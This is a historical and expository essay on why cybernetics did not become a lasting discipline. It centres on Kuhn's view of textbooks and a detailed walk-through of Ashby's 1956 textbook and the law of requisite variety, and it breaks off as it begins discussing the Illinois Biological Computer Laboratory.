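# Ashby's Introduction to Cybernetics and the field that did not become a lasting discipline

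## What cybernetics was and what makes a field last

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues chose the name in 1947, and Wiener defined the field in a book the following year. Over the next two decades it attracted engineers, physiologists, psychologists and anthropologists, along with government money in both the United States and the Soviet Union. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published an early textbook in 1956. In most countries, though, cybernetics never became a self-sustaining discipline, and other fields took over its subject matter. Peters, reviewing Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment, or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age* (2015), dates its rise and decline in the United States to between the 1940s and the 1970s.

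### Feedback

The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, the return of a system's output to its input, so that results influence further action. The household thermostat is the usual example. When the room is colder than the set temperature, the thermostat opens the damper or sends more fuel to the furnace, and when the room is warmer it does the reverse. It responds only to the gap between the actual and desired temperatures, so it works without a weather forecast or measurements of the walls. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, called this kind of feedback negative because it opposes what the system is already doing. James Watt's governor for the steam engine works the same way. Two weights on a spinning shaft swing outwards as the engine speeds up, and their movement closes the steam valves. As the engine slows, the weights drop and the valves open.

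A little algebra shows what the loop buys. Let X be the input, A the factor by which a motor multiplies whatever it receives, and λ the factor by which the loop multiplies the motor's output before subtracting it from the input. The motor then receives Y = X − λAY, which gives Y = X/(1 + λA), and its output is

AY = AX/(1 + λA).

When λA is large, the output stays close to X/λ almost regardless of A, so a worn motor or a heavy load makes little difference. If λA is 9, a motor that loses a tenth of its strength lowers the output by only about 1 per cent. Problems arise when λA approaches −1 and the denominator approaches zero. This can happen when a motor responds late, because a delayed correction may arrive when it pushes the wrong way. The system then swings back and forth, more widely each time. Wiener put the limit on λ at 1 for a device that only delays its input. A badly designed thermostat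 has this fault, and the house is alternately too hot and too cold.

Wiener came to apply this to animals through anti-aircraft gunnery. During the Second World War, he and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to predict the path of an aircraft, and the system they had to describe included the gunner and the pilot. They came to think that voluntary movement depends on feedback. A hand reaching for a pencil, for example, keeps reducing the distance still to go. If they were right, there should be patients whose feedback overcorrects, making their hands overshoot and swing. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, who immediately answered that the condition was well known. Physicians called it purpose tremor, and it often accompanied injury to the cerebellum.

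That confirmation was striking but qualitative. Rosenblueth and Wiener later tried a quantitative test on a leg muscle of the cat, which under load can fall into a rhythmic contraction called clonus. They used methods that engineers had developed for unstable control systems to calculate a rate of about 13.9 contractions a second. The observed rates ran from 7 to 30, mostly between 12 and 17. Wiener thought the agreement excellent, which seems generous given the spread, and the two held back from publishing until they could repeat the work. So in 1948 the case for one science of animals and machines consisted of good mathematics, a persuasive analogy and rather thin physiological results.

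### The Macy conferences and the name

The people behind cybernetics began meeting before the field had a name. In 1942 Rosenblueth presented the ideas about feedback at a New York meeting on the nervous system sponsored by the Josiah Macy Foundation. Warren McCulloch, who studied the organization of the brain, was in the audience. In the winter of 1943–44 Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann brought engineers, physiologists and mathematicians together at Princeton, where each group found it could already use ideas that the others had developed further.

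The Macy conferences grew out of this and ran in New York from 1946 to 1953, chaired by McCulloch. Around twenty people at a time spent two days on informal papers, arguments and shared meals. The Princeton group formed the core, and the organizers added psychologists such as Kurt Lewin, the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead, the economist Oskar Morgenstern and a philosopher. At the first conference, the Princeton veterans mostly taught the newcomers, and the participants agreed to hold a small extra meeting to explain the mathematics in simple language. The conferences were first titled "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems". According to Umpleby's *A Brief History of Cybernetics in the United States* (2008), the physicist Heinz von Foerster proposed adding "Cybernetics" to the front of the title after Wiener's book came out. Written proceedings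 exist only for the last five conferences.

Wiener wanted a new name because mathematicians, statisticians, electrical engineers and neurophysiologists were working on the same problems, using different words for the same notion and sometimes doing the same work three or four times over. Every existing term favoured one of these fields, so Wiener's group coined "cybernetics" from the Greek for steersman, which is also the root, through Latin, of "governor". They meant it as a tribute to James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 paper on governors and to ships' steering engines, an early and well-developed use of feedback. In *Cybernetics or control and communication in the animal and the machine*, a review of Wiener's book, von Neumann (1949) conceded that the new word "may not be illuminating" and relied on the subtitle to orient technically prepared readers.

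Wiener's *Cybernetics* made the word famous, but it could not have supported a degree course. Wiener later described the book as intensely personal and said he had not intended to compile what others had done. The Macy conferences were not a school either, since the participants returned to their careers in other fields. Wiener recognised the need for training. He and Rosenblueth had agreed a five-year plan with the Rockefeller Foundation, alternating between a cardiology institute in Mexico and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and one of the tasks for the MIT periods was "the very difficult problem of devising" a scheme of training for newcomers. The scheme had to teach one person mathematics, physics and engineering, along with a working acquaintance with biology, psychology and medicine.

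### A discipline and a set of ideas

A lasting discipline is a field that trains its own students, appoints its own staff and replaces them when they leave. A field becomes one through institutionalization, the process of acquiring posts, degrees, journals, societies and steady funding. Ideas can be influential without any of this, as long as people in other fields find them useful.

Cybernetics was influential early. In the 1961 preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that engineers had become so familiar with feedback and statistical information that the book risked seeming "trite and commonplace". He also called cybernetics "an existing science". Both remarks may have been fair, but communication engineers' familiarity with these ideas does not show whether a university would replace a cybernetician who retired. The subtitle of Wiener's November 1948 article in *Scientific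 American* had introduced cybernetics as a field "shared by many sciences", and such a field need not have any staff of its own. Umpleby, a cybernetician by training, lists computer science, management, family therapy and political science among the fields that cybernetics influenced, but concedes that it has not thrived as an organized field in American universities.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn observed that heat and the theory of matter were studied for long periods without belonging to any single scientific community. A subject can therefore flourish without a discipline of its own, so counting citations, or machines that use feedback, cannot show whether cybernetics lasted as a discipline.

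### What Kuhn said about textbooks

The idea that a textbook shows a field has settled also comes from Kuhn, usually indirectly. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962) describes how a scientific community forms around a paradigm, an achievement convincing enough to supply the model problems and solutions for later work. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools argue over its foundations, and each writer has to rebuild the subject from the beginning. Afterwards, researchers can leave the foundations to textbook writers and start where the textbooks stop.

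In Kuhn's account, textbooks set out accepted theory and its successful applications, and they also train students. His treatment of this training is the most original part of the argument. In a 1969 postscript he gave the name "exemplars" to the solved problems that students meet in laboratories, in examinations and at the ends of chapters. Students often report that they have understood a chapter perfectly and still cannot do the exercises. Kuhn took this to mean that students learn something from the exercises that they cannot learn from the chapter alone. Newton's law f = ma, for instance, becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²) for a falling body and mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²) for a pendulum. By working through such cases, students learn to see a new situation as resembling one they have already solved, and to see it as their future colleagues do.

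Textbooks also rewrite a field's past so that earlier scientists seem to have worked on today's problems. Chemistry texts credit Robert Boyle with the definition of a chemical element, but Kuhn pointed out that Boyle was paraphrasing a traditional notion to argue that elements do not exist. Kuhn thought this habit was probably useful for training scientists, but it makes any science look more continuous and settled than it was.

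Kuhn called a growing reliance on textbooks "an invariable concomitant" of a field's first paradigm, and wrote that the textbooks of a mature science appear only in the aftermath of a revolution. He also linked the arrival of a paradigm with specialist journals, societies and a claim to a place in the curriculum. Someone who finds a clear introduction with graded exercises, such as Ashby's, may reasonably take it as a sign that the field is mature.

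Kuhn's text does not support inferring a paradigm from the existence of a textbook. He calls reliance on textbooks an "invariable concomitant" of a field's first paradigm, which implies that a field that does not rely on textbooks, or on something equivalent, does not yet have a paradigm. It does not imply that a field with textbooks has one. Kuhn was also describing a community that relies on textbooks, whereas one determined person can write a textbook for a community that does not exist. His remark about revolutions and their aftermath is the best evidence for the inference, but it concerns books that record a consensus. A historian has to examine the community to know whether a particular book does that, so the book cannot itself be evidence of the consensus.

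Kuhn also knew of fields that had textbooks without having consensus. He noted that students in history, philosophy and the social sciences use textbooks alongside original works that offer competing solutions, and he left open which parts of social science had acquired a paradigm at all. He associated new journals and societies with a field's adoption of a paradigm, but only until "the paraphernalia of specialization acquired a prestige of their own". Cybernetics belongs to the later period, when people could found a society or a journal because respectable fields had them. Kuhn also set aside fields such as biochemistry, which arose by recombining mature specialties. Cybernetics, with its mathematicians, physiologists and electrical engineers, looks much more like that case than like the study of electricity before Franklin. In his first chapter, Kuhn compared a picture of science taken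 from textbooks to one of a national culture taken from a tourist brochure.

Kuhn's 1969 postscript moved further from the popular reading. He now held that even the quarrelling schools of an immature field have paradigms of a sort. A field matures when it acquires a particular kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and assures the clever practitioner of success. He added that a paradigm governs a group of practitioners, and a subject matter only through them. Such a group shares the goal of training its successors, which a book can help with, though it cannot appoint them to posts. That goal is close to the definition of a lasting discipline given above.

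### The claim and five questions

The claim to test is that a good early textbook does not guarantee a lasting discipline. One clear counterexample is enough to establish it. Explaining what makes a field last is harder, and cybernetics is unusually useful for this because universities and governments in the United States, Britain, Australia and the Soviet bloc housed it in quite different ways. Five questions make these cases comparable, and Wiener's circle in the late 1940s shows how to apply them.

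1. *What was taught, and to whom?* A public lecture, an optional course for engineers and a full degree are very different things. In the autumn of 1947 the nearest thing to instruction in Wiener's circle was a course on the design of wave filters, which Yuk Wing Lee gave to electrical engineers at MIT.

2. *Who paid?* The Macy Foundation paid for the meetings, while the Rockefeller Foundation supported the work in Mexico. Foundations and ministries can leave as quickly as they arrive. Student fees and a line in a university's regular budget are harder to lose.

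3. *Did the posts outlive their founders?* This comes nearest to the definition itself. Wiener and Rosenblueth had tied their five-year plan to two particular people, one of them a mathematician and the other the head of a physiology laboratory, so there was no post in cybernetics for anybody to inherit.

4. *Was there a shared body of problems?* Here Kuhn's exemplars matter more than his textbooks. Two students from different places should recognize each other's exercises, and agree on what counts as a solution. The Macy participants shared a vocabulary and a great deal of curiosity, which is less than that.

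5. *Under what name did the graduates work?* Usage varied so much that the answer can change with the border. According to the Cybernetics Society, the word in the Soviet Union, and to a lesser extent in Europe, covered large parts of control theory, computation, operational research and the modelling of brains. Americans for some years kept it for feedback systems and regulators, seen mainly as engineering. Someone who designed automata could thus be a cybernetician in Moscow and, with the same training and the same problems, something else in Boston.

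## Ashby's 1956 textbook: what it taught and to whom

Ashby, a psychiatrist, wrote the first cybernetics textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), for physiologists, psychologists and sociologists who wanted to use cybernetics in their own work. Many of them thought they would first need a long study of electronics and advanced mathematics, but Ashby told them that elementary algebra was enough. He thought beginners could do without most of the mathematics in Wiener's *Cybernetics*, which was written for readers who could follow the mathematics or were willing to skip it.

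Ashby wanted the book to give readers a working mastery of the subject rather than be "merely a chat about cybernetics". He included many short exercises, graded by difficulty, with fourteen pages of answers at the back, so a psychologist could learn from the book without a teacher.

### The author and his readers

When the book came out, Ashby was director of research at Barnwood House, a psychiatric hospital in Gloucester. He had studied zoology at Cambridge and medicine at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, and taught himself advanced mathematics while a medical student. He belonged to no university department, so he had no cybernetics students to write for. In a 1973 letter, his wife described the work as a hobby.

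Ashby belonged to the Ratio Club, a London discussion group that included much of the core of British cybernetics. According to Husbands and Holland's *The Ratio Club*, he noted in his journal in September 1949 that the group allowed in "no professors and only young people". He was in his mid-forties and supposed that his youthful looks had helped him get in. The members intended simply to talk until they reached some understanding. This could improve their ideas, but a club had no power to examine students or create academic posts.

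In 1956 Barnwood House, a psychiatric hospital, was funding Ashby's work on cybernetics as a contribution to psychiatry. In his preface he thanked its governors for their "generous support" and explained that the book's many topics were only a means to finding the principles for restoring normal function to a sick organism as complex as a human patient. He hoped that new treatments would follow.

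The readers Ashby named already had professions. He offered them methods to apply to "their own speciality", and a physiologist who worked through all fourteen chapters would be a better-equipped physiologist. The preface mentions no course, degree or examination. The textbooks Kuhn describes train newcomers to join an existing community, whereas Ashby's readers would return to the laboratory or clinic where they already worked. That was a sensible audience for a new subject in 1956, but it meant the book could succeed completely without training anyone to be a cybernetician.

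### Machines as tables of changes

The first of the book's three parts deals with mechanism, by which Ashby meant any regular way of behaving. He wanted to ask what a thing does rather than what it is. He compared cybernetics to geometry, which began as the study of shapes people could find or draw and later came to cover every possible shape. Cybernetics would likewise take "all possible machines" as its subject, whether or not anyone had built them.

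Biologists would have noticed how much Ashby's approach leaves out. Someone studying a fertilized rabbit egg in the older way asks where it gets the energy to grow. Ashby took the energy for granted and asked why the egg becomes a rabbit rather than a dog, a fish or a shapeless mass. He therefore suggested defining cybernetics as the study of systems that are "open to energy but closed to information and ...". *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"*, a study of systems theory and its relation to cybernetics, treats this definition as broader than Wiener's.

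Ashby made the subject easy by assuming that everything changes in finite steps rather than continuously, as a bank balance changes by at least a penny. A reader can then settle every important question by counting. Ashby represented a machine as a table that lists each possible state and the state that follows it, and he called such a table a transformation. One of his first examples is a code that replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet, so that CAT becomes DBU. The table records what changes into what, but not the cause.

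Running the machine means applying the table again and again. If the rule is n′ = 2n − 3, where n′ is the value that follows n, then two steps give

n″ = 2(2n − 3) − 3 = 4n − 9,

and three steps give 8n − 21. With substitution of this kind, which most readers would have learned at school, Ashby could follow a system into the future without a differential equation.

Some tables can be applied only a few times in a row. "Add three", applied to the numbers 1 to 4, turns 2 into 5, which has no entry in the table. Ashby called a transformation closed if everything it produces is already among the things it can act on. The letter code is closed, but "add three" on those four numbers is not. He followed the definition with an exercise that shows how this simple idea is useful.

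Mr C, of the Eccentrics' Chess Club, has a system that prescribes his best move in every position except those in which the player is already mated. The system therefore transforms one position into another. When Mr D hears that this transformation is closed and that C always follows it, he immediately offers to play C for a large stake. D's offer is wise because C can never deliver mate. Closure means that every position C's moves create has an entry in the system, and a position with a mated player has no entry because the game is over. D can work this out without knowing any of the system's moves.

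The exercise is typical of the book at its best. It takes about two minutes, needs no calculation, and teaches the reader a way to prove that something cannot happen. Ashby used the same kind of reasoning for his main theorem.

A closed table in which each state has exactly one successor is what Ashby called a determinate machine. To give the machine an input, he allowed it several tables and let the input decide which one applied. Two machines are coupled when the state of one serves as the input of the other, and if each affects the other in this way there is feedback. In one exercise the two parts are wages, x, and a price index, y. At each step wages rise by the amount by which the index exceeds 100, and the index moves to where wages were:

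x′ = x + y − 100, y′ = x.

If wages and the index both start at 110, they move to 120 and 110, then to 130 and 120. After ten steps wages stand at 1,540 and the index at 990. A companion exercise uses different rules, and from the same starting point both settle back towards 100. A sociologist with no calculus could check every line by hand and see that stability depends on how the parts are connected.

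The rest of Part I builds on coupling. Ashby proved that a whole system is at rest only if each part is at rest under the conditions the other parts provide, and he described each part as having a power of veto. This gave him a short explanation of the homeostat, the machine he was already known for. In it, four magnetic needles act on one another, and a bank of switches with 781,250 possible states sets the strength of their connections. Ashby wired the switches to come to rest only when the needles are stable near the centre, so they keep changing until they reach a combination that holds the needles there, whatever the disturbance.

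Part I also covers the black box, a sealed device that an engineer has to understand from its inputs and outputs alone. Ashby pointed out to his intended readers that a clinician testing a patient with brain damage is in much the same position, as is a psychologist watching a rat in a maze.

### Counting possibilities

Part II introduces variety, Ashby's measure of possibilities. The variety of a set is the number of distinct elements in it, or the logarithm of that number. If the logarithm is to base 2, variety is measured in bits. A set of two possibilities has a variety of one bit, and the 26-letter alphabet has log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. Variety is a property of a set, not of a single thing. In one of his answers, Ashby insisted that the variety of a pamphlet belongs to the set of all the pamphlets it might have been.

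A system whose parts depend on each other has less variety than it would if they varied independently. On a working clock, for example, the exact position of the hour hand determines the position of the minute hand, so the pair has one degree of freedom instead of two. Ashby called such a restriction a constraint. He counted the laws of nature as constraints too, because each one rules out most of what would otherwise be possible.

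He also showed that variety in a determinate machine running undisturbed cannot increase and tends to fall. Suppose a machine has n states and a designer chooses the successor of each at random. The chance that no state leads to a given state is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as n grows. If n is large, an observer who knows only that the machine is in one of its n states can therefore rule out about 37 per cent of them after one step, without observing it again. When two states lead to the same successor, nobody can tell from the machine afterwards which of the two it came from.

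The exercises in this part practise an argument from capacity. In one, the reader works out how many weighings it takes to find one counterfeit coin among 27. The coin's identity has a variety of log₂ 27 bits. A pair of scales has three possible results (left side down, right side down or balanced), so each weighing yields at most log₂ 3 bits, and the minimum is three weighings whatever the method. Part II then covers systems that change by chance and the entropy of the mathematician Claude Shannon, which measures uncertainty when the possibilities have different probabilities. Ashby intended this part to prepare readers to go straight on to Shannon's own work.

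### The game between disturbance and regulator

In Part III Ashby used variety to explain regulation. A regulator is the part of a system that keeps chosen variables within limits despite disturbances. He imagined choosing which of two water baths to buy after recording the temperature of each for a day. The better bath is the one whose record shows no trace of the draughts and cold objects that disturbed it. Likewise, people in a room with a good air conditioner and the blinds drawn can't guess the weather outside. In Ashby's terms, a regulator blocks the flow of variety from the disturbances to the variables that matter. A tortoise does this passively with its shell, and a fencer does it by watching the opponent and parrying.

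In Chapter 11, Ashby examined how much a regulator of the fencer's kind can achieve. He began by setting regulation aside and describing a game between two players, D and R. D chooses a row of a table, then R sees that row and chooses a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R is trying to get an *a*.

| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
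| 3 | c | b | a |

With this table R always wins, by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could force *b* or *c* just as easily. Some other tables don't give R this much control, and little can be said in general without restricting the table.

Ashby therefore assumed that no outcome occurs twice in the same column. If R plays the same column every time, each of D's moves then leads to a different outcome and R has achieved nothing, so R has to respond to D. Suppose that R gives up any particular target and only tries to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible. R obtains some outcome, say *k*, in the first row. To obtain *k* again in the second row, R must move to another column, since *k* cannot appear twice in the same column. With c columns, R can obtain *k* at most c times. Each outcome can therefore cover at most c rows, and a table with r rows leaves at least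 r/c different outcomes.

Ashby illustrated this with a table of nine rows and three columns. The last column below, which is not in his book, gives one of R's best sets of replies.

| D's move | α | β | γ | A best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | f | k | γ, giving k |
| 2 | k | e | f | α, giving k |
| 3 | m | k | a | β, giving k |
| 4 | b | b | b | any, giving b |
| 5 | c | q | c | α, giving c |
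| 6 | h | h | m | α, giving h |
| 7 | j | d | d | α, giving j |
| 8 | a | p | j | γ, giving j |
| 9 | l | n | h | γ, giving h |

The theorem gives a minimum of 9/3 = 3 outcomes, but in this table R cannot do better than five. Row 4 offers only *b*, row 5 offers only *c* and *q*, and none of these letters appears in any other row. The other seven rows need at least three more outcomes. The ratio r/c is only a lower bound, and the minimum for a particular table may be well above it. Ashby noted in a parenthesis that he wanted only the least possible variety, assuming that everything turns out as favourably as possible.

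Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction. If V_D is the variety of D's moves, V_R that of R's moves and V_O that of the outcomes, all in bits, then

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

Nine disturbances have a variety of about 3.17 bits and three moves have about 1.58 bits, so at least about 1.58 bits remain, the variety of three outcomes. Each doubling of the number of moves available to the regulator, R, lowers this minimum by one bit. This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby summed up as "only variety can destroy variety".

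Ashby then returned to regulation. D stands for the disturbances, R for the regulator, and the table for the "hard external world" that determines the outcome of each combination. The outcomes are states of the variables that need protection, such as body temperature, and only some of those states are compatible with life. A regulator succeeds when its responses keep every outcome within the acceptable set.

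### When outcomes repeat, and when chances differ

The assumption about columns is strong. In many real situations different disturbances do the same harm, or none, even if the regulator stays idle. Ashby extended the law to cover this. If an outcome can occur up to k times in a column, it can cover up to k × c rows, and the law becomes

V_O ≥ V_D − log k − V_R.

A tortoise's shell, in this notation, gives its owner a large k.

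One of Ashby's earlier exercises makes a good test. A butler is expecting a guest but does not know which one. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry, so the butler can satisfy any of them by serving sherry to either man or gin to Mrs B. If the cellar holds only sherry, there are three possible guests and one move. The outcome "satisfied" occurs twice in the sherry column, so k is 2. The minimum number of outcomes is 3/(2 × 1) = 1.5, which means there must be at least two. In this case, either man would be satisfied and Mrs B would not.

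For disturbances that arrive continually and with unequal probabilities, Ashby proved the same result with Shannon's entropy. Let H(D) be the uncertainty about the disturbance, H(R) that about the regulator's move and H(E) that about the outcome. A subscript marks what an observer already knows, so H_D(R) is the uncertainty about R's move once D's is known. The condition that outcomes do not repeat becomes H_R(E) ≥ H_R(D): once R's move is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Two ways of writing the joint uncertainty of D and R must agree, so

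H(D) + H_D(R) = H(R) + H_R(D).

Replacing H_R(D) by H_R(E), which is at least as large, gives

H(D) + H_D(R) ≤ H(R) + H_R(E) = H(R, E) ≤ H(R) + H(E),

and therefore

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H_D(R) − H(R).

The lower bound on H(E) is smallest when H_D(R) is zero, meaning that D's move fully determines R's. The inequality is then H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R), the same as before with entropy in place of variety. If R sometimes moves at random, that part of its variety does not lower the bound. If outcomes may repeat, the bound falls by a further constant K, as it fell by log k in the simpler version.

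Regulation therefore depends on how much information the regulator's moves carry about the disturbance. Ashby's rule was that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. He matched it with the tenth theorem in Shannon's paper on communication, which limits the noise that a correction channel can remove from a message. In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (Ashby, 1958), he explained that the law had come out of work on regulation in biology, and that he had recognised its relation to Shannon's theorem only afterwards.

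The link gave him some of the best exercises in the book. An insect has an optic nerve of 100 fibres, each carrying 20 bits a second, and faces ten independent dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any given second. Can the nerve cope? The dangers amount to 10 bits a second and the nerve can carry 2,000, so it has 200 times what it needs. A general then faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of 10⁶ bits a day. Ten signallers each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter:

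10 × 60 × 480 × 2 = 576,000 bits a day.

The divisions produce 10,000,000 bits a day, about seventeen times what the general's intelligence channel can carry, so he cannot achieve complete regulation. Even with perfect intelligence, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day, which is also too little.

Someone who has done both exercises can see the general as an insect with an inadequate optic nerve, which is very close to what Kuhn meant by an exemplar. The law proves that the general must fail, but it does not prove that the insect survives, because the insect also needs legs or wings that can respond correctly to each danger. Ashby's plain "Yes" to the insect exercise is therefore justified only as an answer about the nerve.

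### A law that "owes nothing to experiment"

Ashby argued that no new device or newly discovered element could overthrow his law, because it is a statement about possible arrangements in a rectangular table. He compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot, and concluded that the law "owes nothing to experiment". He was right, because the proof uses only the number of rows and columns and the rule against repeats. Experiments are needed only to supply the tables.

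This certainty has a drawback, which shows in another of his exercises. A ship's bridge can signal one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, which comes to 0.63 + 5.64, or about 6.3 bits a second. Since ships normally steer safely, Ashby concludes that gusts, traffic and shoals "evidently" do not usually produce more than 6.3 bits a second. He uses the law to derive this figure for the disturbance from the capacity of the regulator, without any measurement of the gusts, so no observation of ships could contradict the law. The exercise about the general also leaves out measurement. It gives the figure of 10⁶ bits per division without explaining how an intelligence officer could arrive at it.

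Ashby ended the chapter by showing how many cases his scheme could cover. He treated several simultaneous disturbances as one disturbance with several components. If chance variations in the environment upset the scheme, he redrew the boundary to count them as part of the disturbance. Several interacting regulations, such as a signalman's handling of many trains, became one regulation with complicated parts. He offered all this as proof of the scheme's generality, and mathematically it is. An experimenter may find it less attractive, because if the investigator may move the boundaries until the scheme fits, a failure to fit is never evidence against anything.

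Ashby conceded that the law in its simple form was "intuitively obvious and hardly deserving statement". For example, a press photographer with twenty subjects that each need a different exposure needs a camera with at least twenty settings. Ashby thought the law became powerful for very large systems, and he applied it to dictatorship. He argued that Hitler, whose control over Germany was commonly said to be total, amounted to only one man-power as a regulator. Ashby wrote that whether this was true "must be tested by the future", and that the claim's chief virtue for now was that it was exact.

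Such a test would have to concern the table, since the theorem itself needs none. It would have to measure how many different disturbances arise in a country, how many of them do the same harm, and how much one man can notice and order in a day. Ashby's last chapter complicates the test further by showing that a person can regulate far more than his own capacity allows if he first builds a regulator. Keeping a water bath at the right temperature for a year might take 36,500 corrections of one bit each. Someone who can make a thermostat by selecting 1,000 bits' worth of design gets all those corrections with about a thirty-sixth of the effort. A dictator with a party and a police force has made similar arrangements, so the figure of one man-power covers only what he does in person.

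Shannon's theorems about communication, like Ashby's law of requisite variety, do not depend on physics or experiment, yet they gave engineers plenty to do. They fixed the best possible rate for sending messages through a noisy channel without showing how to reach it, so engineers could try to invent codes that came closer, and everyone could agree on who had succeeded. The law of requisite variety also sets a limit. But to measure how near a real regulator comes to it, a physiologist would first have to list the disturbances, responses and outcomes, and two physiologists could reasonably draw up quite different lists. The 1956 book uses the law mainly to describe systems. It is useful for this, since a designer who applies it will look for a missing channel before blaming the operator.

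The textbook did lead to more theory, at least in Ashby's own work. Asaro's (1999) *Bibliography* of Ashby's writings lists papers on information flows in coordinated systems, on the physical limits of information processing, and, with Roger Conant in 1970, on the need for a regulator to be a model of what it regulates. Most of these came after Ashby had moved to a university chair in the United States, where he at last had graduate students.

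The textbook offered a beginner much less of this. Its exercises are meant to be easy and have answers in the back, while its open problems are enormous. In the first chapter Ashby mentions "psychoses untreated", declining societies and faltering economies, and in the last he wonders whether people could build a regulator of more than human capacity to deal with the ills of society. Between the exercises and these problems there is little that a doctoral student could expect to finish in three years. Kuhn expected a mature field to supply puzzles of that middle size. Ashby seems to have seen that he was leaving his readers at the start of something larger. He called the prospects exciting and then broke off, because "these are not matters for an Introduction".

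### Reviewers and new words

Most reviewers liked the book. Donald MacKay, a pioneer of information theory, reviewed it for *Nature* in 1957. He found the account of how variety decays in a determinate system "particularly illuminating", and he praised how clearly Ashby explained what he meant by terms such as "system", "model" and "black box". The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter, another member of the Ratio Club, welcomed it in the *British Medical Journal*. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave it a more mixed review in *Operations Research*.

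The most common complaint was about vocabulary. MacKay and Jerome Rothstein, who wrote for *The Scientific Monthly*, objected that Ashby had renamed established concepts. He wrote of the transmission of variety where engineers spoke of the transmission of information, of decaying variety where they spoke of entropy, and of components with independence instead of the usual degrees of freedom.

Ashby had a defence for his central term, variety. In the 1958 paper he remarked that the law of requisite variety "uses concepts more primitive than those used by entropy". Variety needs only a count of the possibilities, while entropy also needs their probabilities. The two can differ greatly. Two outcomes with chances of 99 per cent and 1 per cent have a variety of one bit but an entropy of only about 0.08 bits. A psychologist who can list a patient's possible responses but cannot attach probabilities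 to them can therefore use variety but not entropy. "Components with independence" is harder to defend, although the index does include "degrees of freedom". The complaint also bears on the purpose of the field, because Wiener had wanted a common language and the first textbook introduced new terms.

J. R. Ullmann of the National Physical Laboratory, who reviewed the paperback for *The Mathematical Gazette* in 1965, had a different objection, to the philosophical claims that Ashby had placed among the mathematics. Starr reviewed the New York edition for *Management Science*. Together, the reviews brought the book to the attention of doctors, operations researchers, managers and mathematics teachers, as one might expect of a book written for people in other professions. The field was only just getting its own journal, *Cybernetica*, whose first volume included Ashby's 1958 paper.

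### Editions, translations and the missing successor

The book sold well enough to stay in print. Chapman & Hall in London and John Wiley in New York published it in 1956, and Chapman & Hall had reached a third printing by 1958. Science Editions published a paperback in New York in 1963, and Methuen published one in London in 1964 at twelve shillings and sixpence. The Methuen edition kept the original text and preface. Both paperbacks have the same 295 numbered pages as the first edition, including the answers and index.

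Translations came quickly, especially in eastern Europe. Asaro lists Russian and French editions in 1957 and a Spanish one in 1958. Czech, Hungarian and Polish editions followed in 1959, a German one in 1965, and Italian and Bulgarian ones in 1966. Five of these nine languages belonged to countries in the Soviet bloc. Ashby's *Introduction à la cybernétique* (1958), which M. Pillon translated for the Paris publisher Dunod, has the later year on its imprint, but library records show that Dunod made the legal deposit in 1957. The translation dates suggest that publishers were confident people wanted to read about cybernetics, but they do not show how many of those people took a course in it.

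In 1961, five years after Ashby's book, the British cybernetician Gordon Pask published *An Approach to Cybernetics*, with a preface by McCulloch. It is a short survey that introduces general readers to self-organizing systems, teaching machines and the management of industry. It is livelier than Ashby's book on what cyberneticians were building, and better conveys why people found the subject exciting. But it has no graded exercises, so readers learn about cybernetics without learning how to do it. The two books complement each other, but neither prepares a student for a second course.

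No book replaced Ashby's. Principia Cybernetica, a project on cybernetics and systems that went online in the 1990s, recommended it as "still the only real textbook on cybernetics and systems" and called its thinking still very modern despite its age. It is remarkable for a field's only real textbook to be so old. By then, students of physics or economics were using textbooks many generations removed from those of 1956, with the useful problems kept, the rest dropped and new results added.

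The remark is a little unfair to two other authors. *Introduction to cybernetics* (Glushkov, 1966), by the leading Soviet cybernetician Viktor Glushkov, was available in English and covered algorithms, the theory of automata and the programming of digital computers. It had few problems in common with Ashby's book. In 1972 the computer scientist Michael Arbib published *The Metaphorical Brain*, whose subtitle, as he recalls in *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)*, was "An Introduction to Cybernetics as Artificial Intelligence and Brain Theory". Ashby had written in 1956 that cybernetics had its own foundations, but Arbib's subtitle explained it by naming two other fields.

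## The Illinois laboratory and the American Society for Cybernetics

In 1961 Ashby took up a chair at the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL), which Heinz von Foerster had opened on 1 January 1958 in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois at Urbana. The laboratory had a building, paid staff, visiting professors and doctoral students. Umpleby, who received his doctorate from Illinois in 1975, calls it the leading American centre for cybernetics in the 1960s and early 1970s. It closed in the mid-1970s, and nobody succeeded von Foerster.

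Von Foerster came to the field by chance. The historian Albert Müller, in *A Brief History of the BCL* (2000), describes him on his arrival from Vienna in 1949 as a technician and inventor rather than a scientist. He had written a small book on memory that sold badly, but a copy reached McCulloch. McCulloch invited him to that year's Macy conference and helped him get a post at Illinois running a laboratory for electron tubes. The Macy group made him editor of its proceedings, partly to improve his English. By the late 1950s transistors were replacing tubes. Von Foerster spent a sabbatical studying neurophysiology with McCulloch and physiology with Rosenblueth in Mexico. The university then let him start a laboratory more or less as he pleased.

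### Research on Air Force money

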